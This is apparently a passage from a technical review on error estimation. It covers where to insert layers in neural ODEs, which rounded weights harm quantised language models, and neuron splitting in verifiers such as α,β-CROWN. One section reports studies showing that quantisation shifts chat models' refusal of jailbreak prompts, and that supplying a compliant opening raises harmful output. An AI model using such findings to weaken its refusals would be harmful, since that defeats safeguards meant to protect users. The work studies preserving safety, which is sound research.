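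### Does the indicator choose good places?

The main test of placement uses a function of two variables with several peaks and valleys. Hintermüller and colleagues divided its values into five bands and trained networks to classify points by band. The networks had five hidden values per layer and grew from 2 to 15 layers. The researchers used ten random initialisations and, for random placement, averaged ten insertion sequences per initialisation. The table gives means and standard deviations across initialisations, with training times for the stronger and weaker penalty.

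| How layers were placed | Validation loss, λ = 0.01 | Validation loss, λ = 0.001 | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the largest indicator | 0.335 ± 0.079 | 0.150 ± 0.079 | 126 / 226 |
| Dörfler marking, one half | 0.360 ± 0.090 | 0.149 ± 0.054 | 71 / 120 |
| At random | 0.425 ± 0.107 | 0.199 ± 0.070 | 110 / 188 |
| At the smallest indicator | 0.577 ± 0.095 | 0.391 ± 0.120 | 112 / 156 |
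| 15 equal steps from the start | 0.384 ± 0.173 | 0.166 ± 0.074 | 14 / 21 |

Inserting layers where the indicator was largest gave a mean validation loss 21.2% and 24.8% lower than random insertion, and 42.0% and 61.7% lower than insertion where the indicator was smallest. At the weaker penalty, the resulting networks classified 97.0% of the validation points correctly, compared with 95.5% for random insertion and 86.7% for insertion at the smallest indicator. Dörfler marking with a fraction of one half gave similar results and took a little over half as long.

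The indicator clearly identifies bad places for a new layer, but the evidence that it beats random insertion is weaker. At λ = 0.001 the mean loss is 0.049 lower, but the standard deviations are 0.07 to 0.08 over only ten initialisations. The rules shared the same starting weights, so comparing them within each initialisation might give a clearer answer, but the paper reports only their separate averages.

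The loss was 12.9% and 9.8% lower than with the uniform grid. This comparison is hard to interpret because the uniform networks trained for about a tenth of the time. They met the gradient tolerance in six of ten runs at the stronger penalty and one of ten at the weaker. They still had a lower mean loss than networks grown by random insertion, so spacing layers evenly seems to help a good deal by itself. At λ = 0.01, the layers placed by the indicator also ended up fairly evenly spaced, so some of the advantage over random insertion may come from avoiding long gaps. A rule that always split the longest interval would have tested this, but the paper does not include one.

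### Unfinished training

Hintermüller and colleagues checked the size of the estimate on a simpler task, the Swiss roll, in which a network must separate points on two interleaved spirals. The networks had four hidden values per layer and grew from 2 to 12 layers. To approximate the ideal value of J, they halved every interval of the finished network twice, retraining each time, which gave 48 layers.

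For λ between 0.01 and 0.0001, the indicator followed the true error closely and the effectivity was of order one. The effectivity was sometimes slightly too low for the shallowest networks. The paper suggests that the neglected remainder may cause this, though the two-layer example shows that the smoothed values can also cause an underestimate. For λ of 0.00001 or less, the effectivity drifted away from one as the networks got deeper. Training also failed to reach the tolerance more often. At the weakest penalty, when layers were inserted where the indicator was largest, only 55% of the training stages reached the tolerance, and the paper concludes that the accuracy of the estimate cannot be judged there.

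When training is unfinished, the gap between a network and its ideal has two parts. Suppose the ideal J is 0.10, the best possible five-layer network has 0.12, and training stops at 0.20. Of the 0.10 gap, 0.02 comes from having too few layers and 0.08 from poor weights. Splitting an interval doesn't directly address the poor weights, whichever interval is chosen.

The indicator misses most of this second part because its reference, the smoothed weights, matches the network's own weights at every layer position. The method therefore assumes zero error at those positions, however far the network's weights are from the ideal ones. This is justified at the end of training, because the gradient is then zero for every change in the weights that the network can make, and an error at the layer positions adds nothing to the first-order formula (Galerkin orthogonality again). If training stops early,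 the gradient is not zero and the formula lacks a term that can't be computed without the ideal weights.

Minakowski and Richter's estimator did include the optimiser's error, because their differential equation determined the solution itself. A neural ODE determines the hidden values once the weights are set, but the weights can be found only by completing the optimisation.

A stronger penalty makes training easier to finish but restricts what the network can learn. On the Swiss roll, λ = 0.01 gave at most 95.5% validation accuracy, while λ = 0.001 gave over 99% with every marking rule. At λ = 0.0001, the result depended heavily on whether training reached the tolerance. Dörfler marking with a fraction of one half reached it at every stage and classified every validation point correctly. Insertion at the largest indicator failed to reach it at some stages and ended at 86%. The paper gives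 no spread for these results, so they don't show that one marking rule is generally better.

### A bound based on how the weights bend

Krishnanunni, Scott and Bui-Thanh (2026), in *An optimal control approach for neural network architecture adaptation*, define the true network as one whose weights vary continuously with depth and are twice differentiable within each interval. The actual network's weights vary linearly between layers. The theory assumes that both networks solve the state and adjoint equations exactly, so the only error comes from approximating curved weights by straight lines. To solve the equations nearly exactly in practice, the method takes four small Euler steps between each pair of layers.

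For an interval of length h, the estimated bound on its share of the error is

E = (h³/16) · (|W″| S_W + |b″| S_b)

Here W″ and b″ are the second derivatives of the weights and biases (the constants a layer adds to its weighted sums) with respect to depth, estimated from differences between neighbouring layers. S_W and S_b are the sums, over the training examples, of the largest sensitivity of the loss to the weights and to the biases in that interval. E is again local error times sensitivity, with a maximum in place of each exact value. The method inserts a layer where E is largest.

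The bound can be much larger than the error. At a minimum of the loss, the weight gradients from different training examples largely cancel, but S_W adds their sizes without regard to direction. The computed value is also not a guaranteed bound, because it uses estimated second derivatives and neglects the remainder.

Krishnanunni and colleagues report that the bound closely matched the true error in a test on a smooth function of two variables. However, they assumed the true network's loss was about zero instead of computing that network, so their "true error" was the loss of the network they had trained. The match shows that the bound falls as the network improves, but not that it distinguishes a shortage of layers from other causes of error.

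The method had the lowest test error on both of the paper's main tasks. On the smooth function, its mean squared error was 0.000009, against 0.000038 for a conventional network of the same final depth, but training took 46 minutes instead of 9. Stopping training after 14 minutes gave an error of 0.000025. On the other task, reconstructing the initial swirl of a fluid from ten later measurements, its relative error was 0.161, against 0.166 for the conventional network and 0.170 to 0.172 for the other methods. These differences are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

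The paper's label "random layer insertion" is also misleading. According to an appendix, this comparison uses the same procedure as the proposed method but inserts the layer where the estimated error is smallest. Its error on the smooth function was about ten times that of the proposed method. Like the corresponding comparison in Hintermüller and colleagues' paper, this is evidence that the ranking is informative, but it does not show that the method does better than random placement.

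Krishnanunni and colleagues keep the version of each network with the lowest validation loss, a common way to avoid overfitting. They also acknowledge that this version may not be at a minimum of the training loss, which their theorem requires, and that the estimate may be inaccurate if the network is far from one.

### From small networks to transformers

Both papers assign error to layers without requiring anyone to specify the correct hidden values by hand, but only for very small networks. In the five-class task, the hidden part of a network has 480 weights and biases at 15 layers. The error formula also needs smooth non-linear functions, such as the tanh used in both papers. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, has a sharp corner and would need smoothing first.

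The quantity of interest is the training objective over all the examples, not the answer to one question. This simplifies the method because, after training, small changes in the weights have no first-order effect on the objective. They do have a first-order effect on most other quantities, such as the output for a single input, so estimating the error in those would also require calculating how the weights respond to the residuals.

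The ideal network has the same width and training examples as the actual network, so it can still reproduce errors in the data or give a bad answer to a new question. In such a case the indicator could be close to zero at every layer even though the answer is wrong, because it estimates only what the network loses by having too few layers.

Transformers, the design behind large language models, are also residual, since each block adds its output to a running list of values. Neither paper tests one, and there are reasons to doubt that a transformer's weights vary smoothly with depth. Ordinary training may discourage large weights, but it does not usually penalise differences between neighbouring blocks. Reordering the hidden units inside a transformer block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the block's function unchanged but can make its weights look very different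 from its neighbour's. In the two papers' networks, each unit adds to one fixed position in the running list, so reordering the units in one layer alone would change the network's function.

A fairer test would compare what neighbouring blocks do to the same input, rather than their weights. If their outputs changed gradually with depth, a continuous reference might still make sense. Otherwise, averaging two neighbouring blocks would be a poor guess at what should lie between them, and the reference would have to come from somewhere else, such as a more precise copy of the same model.

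## Finding which rounded weights damage a compressed language model

Numerical analysts have long used a higher-precision version of the same computation as the reference. A computer that keeps a fixed number of digits rounds nearly every intermediate result, and each rounding slightly changes whatever depends on it. Griewank's *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (2012) recounts that Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish computer scientist, thought of a way to trace and estimate these errors in 1970. His method uses the same backward pass that now trains neural networks.

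### Linnainmaa's backward pass

Linnainmaa (1976), in *Taylor Expansion of the Accumulated Rounding Error*, defined a step's local rounding error as its rounded result minus the exact result for the inputs it actually received. A first-order formula estimates the error in the final answer from these local errors and the answer's sensitivity to each one. His Algorithm T finds all the sensitivities in one backward pass, storing five numbers per operation.

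For example, suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits and computes u² − v² for u = 1.02 and v = 1.01. It rounds u² from 1.0404 to 1.04 and v² from 1.0201 to 1.02, so the local errors are −0.0004 and −0.0001. The derivatives of the answer with respect to the two squares are 1 and −1, so the errors contribute −0.0004 and 0.0001 to the answer. These contributions add up to the whole error of −0.0003, since the calculator gives 0.02 and the exact answer is 0.0203. Most of the error comes from rounding u². Computing (u + v)(u − v) instead gives 2.03 × 0.01 = 0.0203, with no rounding.

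Linnainmaa considered the first-order terms accurate enough for most purposes. He also gave an algorithm for the second-order terms, but the storage it needs grows with the square of the number of operations. Even the first-order method was slow at the time. When he evaluated a polynomial of degree 1,000, computing the derivatives as well made the program take about 20 times as long.

Griewank points out that the same formula leads to the dual-weighted residual method if the local errors come from approximating a differential equation instead of from rounding. He also mentions a program by Koichi Kubota that used the derivatives to decide how many digits each part of a calculation needed. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) similarly bounds how much the errors in each weighted sum affect a neural network's output, and uses the bounds to decide where lower precision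 is acceptable.

### Storing weights in fewer bits

Quantisation means rounding a network's weights to save memory. Language models usually store each weight in 16 bits, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. Using 4 bits per weight reduces that to about a quarter, but allows each weight only 16 possible values, and using 2 bits allows only four.

The basic rounding method, described in *Task-Circuit Quantization* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2025), spaces the allowed values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each row of a weight matrix. If a row runs from −0.3 to 0.6, the four 2-bit values are −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6. A weight of 0.14 rounds to 0, and a weight of 0.29 rounds to 0.3.

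GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate. If two inputs to a unit are always equal, lowering one's weight by 0.1 and raising the other's by 0.1 leaves the unit's output unchanged. Xiao and colleagues applied GPTQ to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The model scored 66.5% before rounding, 66.6% at 8 bits, 63.0% at 4 bits, 56.3% at 3 bits and 26.7% at 2 bits.

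Anyone who has both the original and the compressed model can find the exact error in every weight by subtraction. An error in one weight also doesn't carry into another, as an error in one layer can carry into the next, because the network does not compute one weight from another. The remaining problem is to find which of several billion small errors matter.

### Two estimates of the damage

Let δᵢ be the rounded value of weight i minus its original value. (The sign is the reverse of the usual local error because the calculation starts from the original model and estimates what rounding does to it.) The change in a quantity of interest J is then approximately

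ΔJ ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

Here gᵢ is the sensitivity of J to weight i, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The first sum is the first-order formula, with rounding errors as the local errors. The second sum adds curvature and the interactions between pairs of weights.

For 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries, so practical methods simplify it. *Optimal Brain Damage*, a method from around 1990 for deleting unimportant weights, ignores interactions between weights and estimates the damage from each one as ½Hᵢᵢδᵢ². Deleting a weight w means changing it by −w, so its score is ½Hᵢᵢw². GPTQ keeps the interactions but works on one layer at a time. It uses the squared change in the layer's outputs as J, so H depends only on the layer's inputs.

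Both methods leave out the first-order sum. For GPTQ the sum is exactly zero, because the unrounded layer reproduces its own outputs and no change in the weights can reduce the error below zero. For the training loss it is zero if training has reached a minimum, because if any gᵢ were not zero, a small change in that weight would lower the loss. Language models don't reach an exact minimum, and the loss on new text differs from the training loss, so in practice the sum is small but not zero.

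None of this applies to a quantity such as the log-probability of refusing a request. Training stops near a minimum of the training objective, but the probability of refusal may still change steeply with the weights there. The slope is likely to be small for requests that the model almost always refuses, because that probability can hardly go higher, and larger for borderline requests.

Suppose a model has three weights that do not interact, and training has reached a minimum of the loss. The table gives each weight's rounding error (δᵢ) and that error's effect on the loss (½Hᵢᵢδᵢ²) and on the log-probability of refusing a certain request (gᵢδᵢ).

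| Weight | Rounding error | Curvature of loss | Change in loss | Sensitivity of refusal | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 3 | −0.6 |
| b | 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.1 | 2 | 0.01 | −4 | −0.4 |
| All | | | 0.08 | | −0.9 |

A change of −0.9 in the log-probability of refusal multiplies its probability by about 0.41. If only one weight can stay unrounded, weight b is the best choice for protecting the loss. But rounding b slightly increases refusal, so keeping it unrounded would change the total effect on refusal from −0.9 to −1.0, and weight a is the better choice for protecting refusal.

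The two effects also shrink at different rates. Halving all the rounding errors would reduce the rise in the loss to a quarter of its size (0.02), but the change in refusal only to half (−0.45). A developer who checked only the loss could miss a substantial change in refusal.

### Keeping a few weights at 16 bits

Xiao and colleagues use the known rounding errors to choose a small number of weights to leave unrounded. They first quantise the whole model as a trial and record how far each weight moves. They then run the original model on calibration examples, usually from the task they care about, and compute the derivative of the prediction loss L with respect to every weight. The score of a weight W, with trial value W_q, is

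|W| · |∂L/∂W| · |W_q − W|

averaged over the examples. The method leaves the highest-scoring weights, usually about 0.35% of the total, at 16 bits, and GPTQ rounds the rest. Counting 32 bits for each weight left at 16, presumably because its position also has to be stored, the average for a 2-bit model is about 2.1 bits per weight.

The product of the last two factors is the size of the weight's first-order contribution, while the product of the first two estimates the effect of deleting the weight. Xiao and colleagues include |W| because a weight near an allowed value would otherwise score close to zero, even if the network depends on it heavily. A score near zero would correctly estimate the damage from the trial rounding, since a weight that barely moves does little harm. But GPTQ adjusts the other weights differently once some stay at 16 bits, so a weight that barely moved in the trial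 may move further in the final model. With all three factors, the score is useful for ranking weights but no longer estimates a change in the loss.

Taking absolute values prevents the derivatives from different examples from cancelling. A high score therefore means that rounding the weight is likely to change the loss on individual examples, even if it raises the loss on some and lowers it on others.

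The main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and on MMLU, averaged over three runs with different calibration examples. All the baselines except GPTQ also give some weights more bits than others.

| Method | GSM8k, 2-bit | MMLU, 2-bit | GSM8k, 3-bit | MMLU, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 2.9% | 26.8% | 52.0% | 56.3% |
| SqueezeLLM | 2.1% | 26.3% | 50.0% | 59.7% |
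| SPQR | 1.2% | 25.9% | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| SliM-LLM | 20.1% | 34.8% | 66.2% | 62.0% |
| Task-Circuit Quantization | 36.1% | 49.2% | 67.1% | 63.3% |
| Original model, 16-bit | 73.5% | 66.5% | 73.5% | 66.5% |

Task-Circuit Quantization has a large advantage at 2 bits. On Spider, which requires turning questions into database queries, it scored 21.9%, while no other method scored above 0.2%. The original model scored 67.6%. SPQR's 2-bit results may understate what it can do, because it had to use 1-bit values for most weights to stay within the memory budget. At 3 bits, the advantage over SliM-LLM is much smaller, and on GSM8k it is within the variation between runs. The paper's claim that the method recovers 96% of the original MMLU score at 3 bits is based on a score of 63.9% from a separate comparison of scoring rules, whereas the three-run average gives 95%.

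That separate comparison kept everything the same except the score used to choose the weights:

| Score | MMLU, 2-bit | MMLU, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 33.0% | 59.8% |
| Derivative, summed with its sign | 34.2% | 61.7% |
| Squared derivative | 41.8% | 62.2% |
| Absolute derivative | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| Absolute derivative × rounding error | 47.8% | 63.2% |
| Absolute derivative × size of the weight | 47.9% | 63.3% |
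| All three factors | 49.2% | 63.9% |

Multiplying the absolute derivative by the rounding error raised the 2-bit score by 5 points, which supports combining sensitivity with local error. However, multiplying by the size of the weight instead worked just as well, even though weight size contains no information about rounding. The exact rounding errors therefore seem useful but less important than one might expect, possibly because 2-bit rounding changes the model so much that a first-order estimate is no longer accurate.

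The choice of calibration examples mattered more than the choice among the better scores. On the humanities part of MMLU, the 2-bit model got 48.0% right when the examples were humanities questions, 37.6% when they were science and maths questions, and 31.2% when they were Wikipedia text. Some of this difference comes from GPTQ, which also uses the examples when it adjusts weights. Still, the result is similar to that for finite element meshes, where refining cells for one goal did little for another.

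The method is fairly fast. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, computing the derivatives took 2.8 hours and rounding the weights took 0.6 hours, though computing the derivatives required 93 gigabytes of memory.

### Refusal before and after rounding

Neither maths scores nor the usual quantisation objective shows much about refusal. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that a method designed only to reproduce each layer's outputs gets no signal when safety behaviour deteriorates.

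*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured refusal directly in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. One of its two settings used 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of refusing. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them and the 4-bit quantised version with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). An 8-bit version showed no clear change.

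This did not make the model better at recognising harm. In an exploratory test, the 4-bit version also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. The other two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts. The study's primary test used 562 plainly harmful requests, and Kaya supplied the first eight tokens (words or parts of words) of a compliant reply to each. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B then produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original, while the other two models showed no significant change. Those figures come from an automated judge. Kaya's own labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 points, with a wide interval.

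Kaya then tested whether these changes depended on the particular rounding errors or only on their size. One test reversed the sign of every error, so a weight that had gone up by 0.01 went down by 0.01. This reverses the first-order sum but leaves the second-order sum unchanged, since each second-order term multiplies two errors. For Llama, the original errors changed compliance by −10.3 points and the reversed errors by +3.7. The part of the effect that changes sign is therefore −7.0 points (half the difference), and the part that does not is −3.3 (half the sum). For Qwen2.5-3B with the supplied opening, the two parts are +4.6 and +1.6.

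Neither reversed model differed significantly from its original, but the part of the shift that changes sign under reversal is clearly different from zero in both cases. Most of each shift therefore looks like a first-order effect. If so, random errors of the same size should help about as often as they harm, and the average change across six such versions of each model was close to zero. Six is a small sample, though, given how much individual versions varied, from −7.3 to +6.5 points for Llama.

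The clearest evidence comes from changing the size of the errors. With errors half as large, Llama's compliance fell by 5.8 points, more than half the full effect. The loss on the original model's replies to harmless prompts rose by only 0.005 per token, compared with 0.038 for the full errors. This is not the training loss, so it need not behave like the loss in the three-weight example, but the pattern is similar.

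Likelihood also did not reliably predict which quantised models would change. The MXFP4 format raised this loss the most in all three models but did not shift Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour with the supplied opening. Kaya recommends comparing each quantised model with its original, which seems right given how much the results varied between formats. However, the experiments treat the rounding error as a whole, so they do not show which layers or weights cause the change.

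### Protecting the weights that matter for safety

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) tried to identify the weights whose rounding damages safety and fairness in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For each weight, they squared the derivative of a loss on harmful requests, averaged it over 128 examples, and subtracted the same measure for ordinary requests. Weights with a high score should matter more for safety than for general ability. They added a similar score for fairness, left the top 60% of weights at 16 bits, and reduced the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

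AWQ rescales weights before rounding to protect those that multiply large inputs. It rescales the inputs the opposite way, so the network's function stays the same but the rounding errors change.

The largest effects were on harmful requests in Korean and Arabic. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

| Model and language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
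| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |

Al Hakim and colleagues present these results as a success for the method, and safer replies are welcome, but the results are puzzling as evidence about which rounding errors caused the damage. Leaving a weight unrounded only removes that weight's error, so protecting the right weights should bring Llama's Korean score back to about 15%. For the score to reach 66%, the errors in the remaining 40% of weights would have to make the model much safer than the original, unless something else in the procedure differed.

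That is possible in principle. In the three-weight example, protecting a and c would leave only the error in b, which increases refusal. But the score used here leaves out both the rounding error and the sign of the derivative, so it cannot identify the errors that reduce safety. A general breakdown also seems unlikely, because the protected models did about as well as the originals on an instruction-following test.

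Protecting 60% of the weights also limits how much the model can be compressed. With those weights at 16 bits and the other 40% at 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, so the model is only 30% smaller than the original. Xiao and colleagues protected fewer than one weight in 200. For Llama, Al Hakim and colleagues also tried protecting 40% and 20% of the weights, and even then fewer attacks succeeded than against the original model on two English tests.

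They compared their score on those tests with one from an earlier method, Q-resafe, which multiplies each weight by its derivative. They conclude that the new score works better, mainly because of the fairness results. The safety results are mixed. The Q-resafe score gave fewer successful attacks on one test at all three levels of protection, and the new score gave fewer on the other. The second test has only 300 prompts, and with 60% of weights protected, the two scores gave similar numbers of successful attacks, 22 and 25.

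A more convincing experiment would rank weights by rounding error times the derivative of refusal with respect to each weight, keeping the sign, and protect a small fraction of the highest-ranked ones. It would then test whether refusal returned to its original rate, and whether protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights had the same effect.

### When the original model is wrong

The local errors in this section measure only how far the quantised model departs from the original. If a quantised Llama-3.1-8B matched the original exactly, every local error would be zero, but the model would still give safe replies to only 15.2% of the harmful requests in Korean. A rounding error that raised this figure would count as a departure from the original even though it improved the model.

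The sign of a contribution can show which rounding errors happen to help, as the error in b does in the three-weight example. The sign does not indicate what value b should have had.

*Q-realign* (2026) addresses a case where the uncompressed model is the wrong reference. Fine-tuning (further training for a specialised use) can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and an accurate quantisation would preserve the damage. The method instead adjusts each layer's quantisation to restore the separation between kinds of request that fine-tuning had blurred in the hidden values. This took less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a model with 7 billion weights.

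## Proving a safety property by finding the neuron that loosens the bound

The original network is the right reference for questions about what that network can do. In verification, the question is whether any input in a given range makes the network break a stated rule. Nobody can try every input, so a verifier (a program that tries to prove the rule always holds) replaces the network with a simpler version and calculates a limit that no output can exceed. The simplification makes this limit looser than necessary. Tracing the looseness to individual neurons shows which ones need more careful treatment.

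The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and computes five scores from five numbers describing the state of the aircraft. The lowest score determines the advice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how current verifiers handle ten properties of these networks. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to a single network each, for a total of 186 cases.

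Suppose a rule forbids a certain turn whenever another aircraft is in a given range of positions. The rule holds if some safer turn always has a lower score than the forbidden one. The margin is the safer turn's score minus the forbidden turn's score. The quantity of interest, J, is a guaranteed upper limit on the margin over the whole range, so a value below zero proves the rule.

### Straight lines around an uncertain neuron

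The neurons in ACAS Xu are ReLUs, which pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero. If a neuron's sum z is positive for every input in the range, or negative for every input, the neuron acts as a straight line and causes no difficulty. An uncertain neuron has a sum that can be either. If z runs from a negative value l to a positive value u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The right-hand side is a straight line that touches the ReLU at both ends of the range. The gap between them is largest at z = 0, where it is −lu/(u − l). The line αz is a lower bound for any slope α between 0 and 1. Replacing the neuron with these two lines is called a linear relaxation.

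The gap is the local error, measured against the exact ReLU. At any input, it is between zero and a known maximum. If neuron A has a range of −1 to 3 and neuron B a range of −1 to 1, their maximum gaps are 3/4 = 0.75 and 1/2 = 0.5.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) includes a small network for which lines prove a property that ranges alone can't. Its two inputs lie between −2 and 2. One hidden neuron receives x₁ + x₂, the other receives −x₁ − x₂, and the output is minus the sum of the two neurons' outputs. The task is to prove that the output is always above −5. Each hidden neuron can output up to 4, so adding the ranges gives a lower limit of −8, which is too low to prove the property. The upper lines are 2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 2 − (x₁ + x₂)/2. They add up to 4, so the output is at least −4 and the property holds. The lines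 give a tighter limit because they account for the fact that the two neurons' outputs are never both large.

### Passing coefficients backward

In a deeper network, the verifier starts with a coefficient of 1 at the margin and works back to the inputs, as the ordinary backward pass does. A neuron that is always on leaves its coefficient unchanged, and one that is always off sets it to zero. If an uncertain neuron has a positive coefficient, a higher output would raise the margin, so the verifier uses the upper line to get a safe upper limit. If the coefficient is negative, it uses the lower line.

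The upper line crosses z = 0 at a height equal to the largest gap. Each uncertain neuron with a positive coefficient therefore adds its coefficient times its largest gap to the limit. At the inputs, only a linear function remains, and it reaches its highest value with each input at one end of its range.

These coefficients are sensitivities of the simplified network, so they can differ from the ordinary derivatives. At an input where B receives −0.5, B is off and the ordinary derivative through it is zero. The verifier's coefficient is not zero, because some other input in the range turns B on. The limit also has no remainder, because the lines enclose the ReLU over its whole range, whereas a tangent is accurate only near one point.

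Several of the strongest verifiers use methods from the CROWN family, which propagate linear bounds of this kind. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced one of these methods, α-CROWN, which uses gradients to adjust the slopes of the lower lines and tighten the limit.

### Which neuron to split

If the coefficients of A and B are 0.2 and 2, the weighted gaps are 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 and 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. A has the larger gap, but B can loosen the limit much more. A verifier that uses this score therefore splits B first, handling the inputs that turn B on separately from those that turn it off. In each case B's output is exactly a linear function of its input, so its gap disappears.

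To check whether this helps, suppose the network has two inputs between −1 and 1, that A receives 1 + x₁ + x₂ and B receives (x₁ − x₂)/2, and that

margin = 0.2 ReLU(1 + x₁ + x₂) + 2 ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/2) + 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 3

The linear terms at the end could come from neurons that are always on. Replacing A and B with their upper lines makes the margin −1.7 + 1.15x₁ + 1.15x₂, which reaches 0.6 when both inputs are 1.

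| Treatment | Upper limit on the margin |
|---|---|
| Lines for A and B | 0.6 |
| Split A | 0.6 |
| Split B | −0.4 |
| True maximum | −0.4 |

Splitting B proves the rule in one step, but splitting A doesn't help because the limit is still 0.6 for the inputs that turn A on.

The score can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the margin is 0.2 ReLU(1 + x₁ + x₂) + 2 ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/2) − 2.25. The ranges, coefficients and weighted gaps are the same as before, but now the limit is 0.05 and the true maximum is −0.05. The simplified margin is highest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where B's input is 1 and its upper line touches the ReLU. All of the excess therefore comes from A, so splitting A proves the rule and splitting B does not help.

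The mistake arises because the score uses the largest gap anywhere in a neuron's range. Measuring each gap at the input where the simplified margin is highest would give 0 for A and 1.0 for B in the first network, and 0.1 for A and 0 for B in the second. This measure can also mislead, because a split may change which input gives the highest simplified margin.

Rescaling a neuron leaves its weighted gap unchanged, but other ways of rewriting a network can loosen the bound without changing the function the network computes. Ladner and colleagues' competition included Relusplitter, a program that turns a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify, by making stable neurons uncertain. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, replacing it with 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) gives the same value but introduces two uncertain neurons, each with a gap of 0.5.

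### Branch and bound

One split is rarely enough. Bunel and colleagues describe a general procedure called branch and bound, which resembles the estimate, mark and refine loop for meshes, with neurons in place of cells. In terms of the margin, it works as follows:

1. Calculate an upper limit on the margin for the current set of inputs.
2. If the limit is below zero, discard the set, because it cannot contain a violation.
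3. Otherwise, look for an actual input in the set that breaks the rule. If there is one, the rule is false.
4. If there is none, split the set in two and repeat the procedure for each part.

A verifier is complete if it can settle every case given enough time. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains that bounds such as CROWN's are incomplete by themselves, and that splitting makes them complete. However, each split can double the remaining work, and an ACAS Xu network could in principle require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Bunel and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. The running time depends on discarding large sets early, which requires choosing good splits.

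Trying every split before choosing one would be the most careful method, but for an ACAS Xu network it could take 600 calculations (two per neuron) before every decision. A score based on the backward coefficients needs only one pass. Bunel and colleagues also designed a rule that needs little computation and uses the network's structure to choose a ReLU. They report that their improved methods were in some cases almost 100 times as fast as earlier ones, though this includes changes to the bounds as well as to the choice of splits.

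One can also split the range of an input instead of a neuron. Bunel and colleagues found that existing rules for splitting inputs worked well on small problems but were either slow with many inputs or ineffective on convolutional networks, the usual design for images. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so halving their ranges quickly produces small sets of inputs, whereas a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs to split.

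Results on ACAS Xu suggest that splitting can matter more than the quality of the bounds. The property being checked holds in 139 of the 186 cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved 54 of these. Agate, an unfinished tool, proved 85 with plain ranges and input splitting. The comparison isn't controlled, because Agate ran on a graphics card and SuperSimple on ordinary processors. Five tools more advanced than these two proved all 139, including α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's bounds with splitting.

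### What current verifiers can prove

Three of those five tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, also found counterexamples in all of the other 47 ACAS Xu cases, so the networks violate the properties tested in those cases. Each case had a time limit of 116 seconds. The original attempts to check these properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

α,β-CROWN won the competition. It includes the split conditions in its bounds, adds further constraints called cutting planes, and runs many cases at once on a graphics card. Vibecheck, in second place, also combines bounds with splitting, and its developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The table compares α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple on ACAS Xu and three sets of image classifiers.

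| Benchmark | Cases | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Proved by SuperSimple | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 54 | 0 |
| CORA | 180 | 25 | 21 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 0 | 40 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 27 | 0 | 22 |

The small number of proofs on CORA does not indicate failure, because the property was false in most of the solved cases. SuperSimple's zero on CIFAR-100 is also less surprising given that the benchmark's organisers had removed cases that basic CROWN could prove. Still, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the harder cases that remained, on networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, in at most 100 seconds each.

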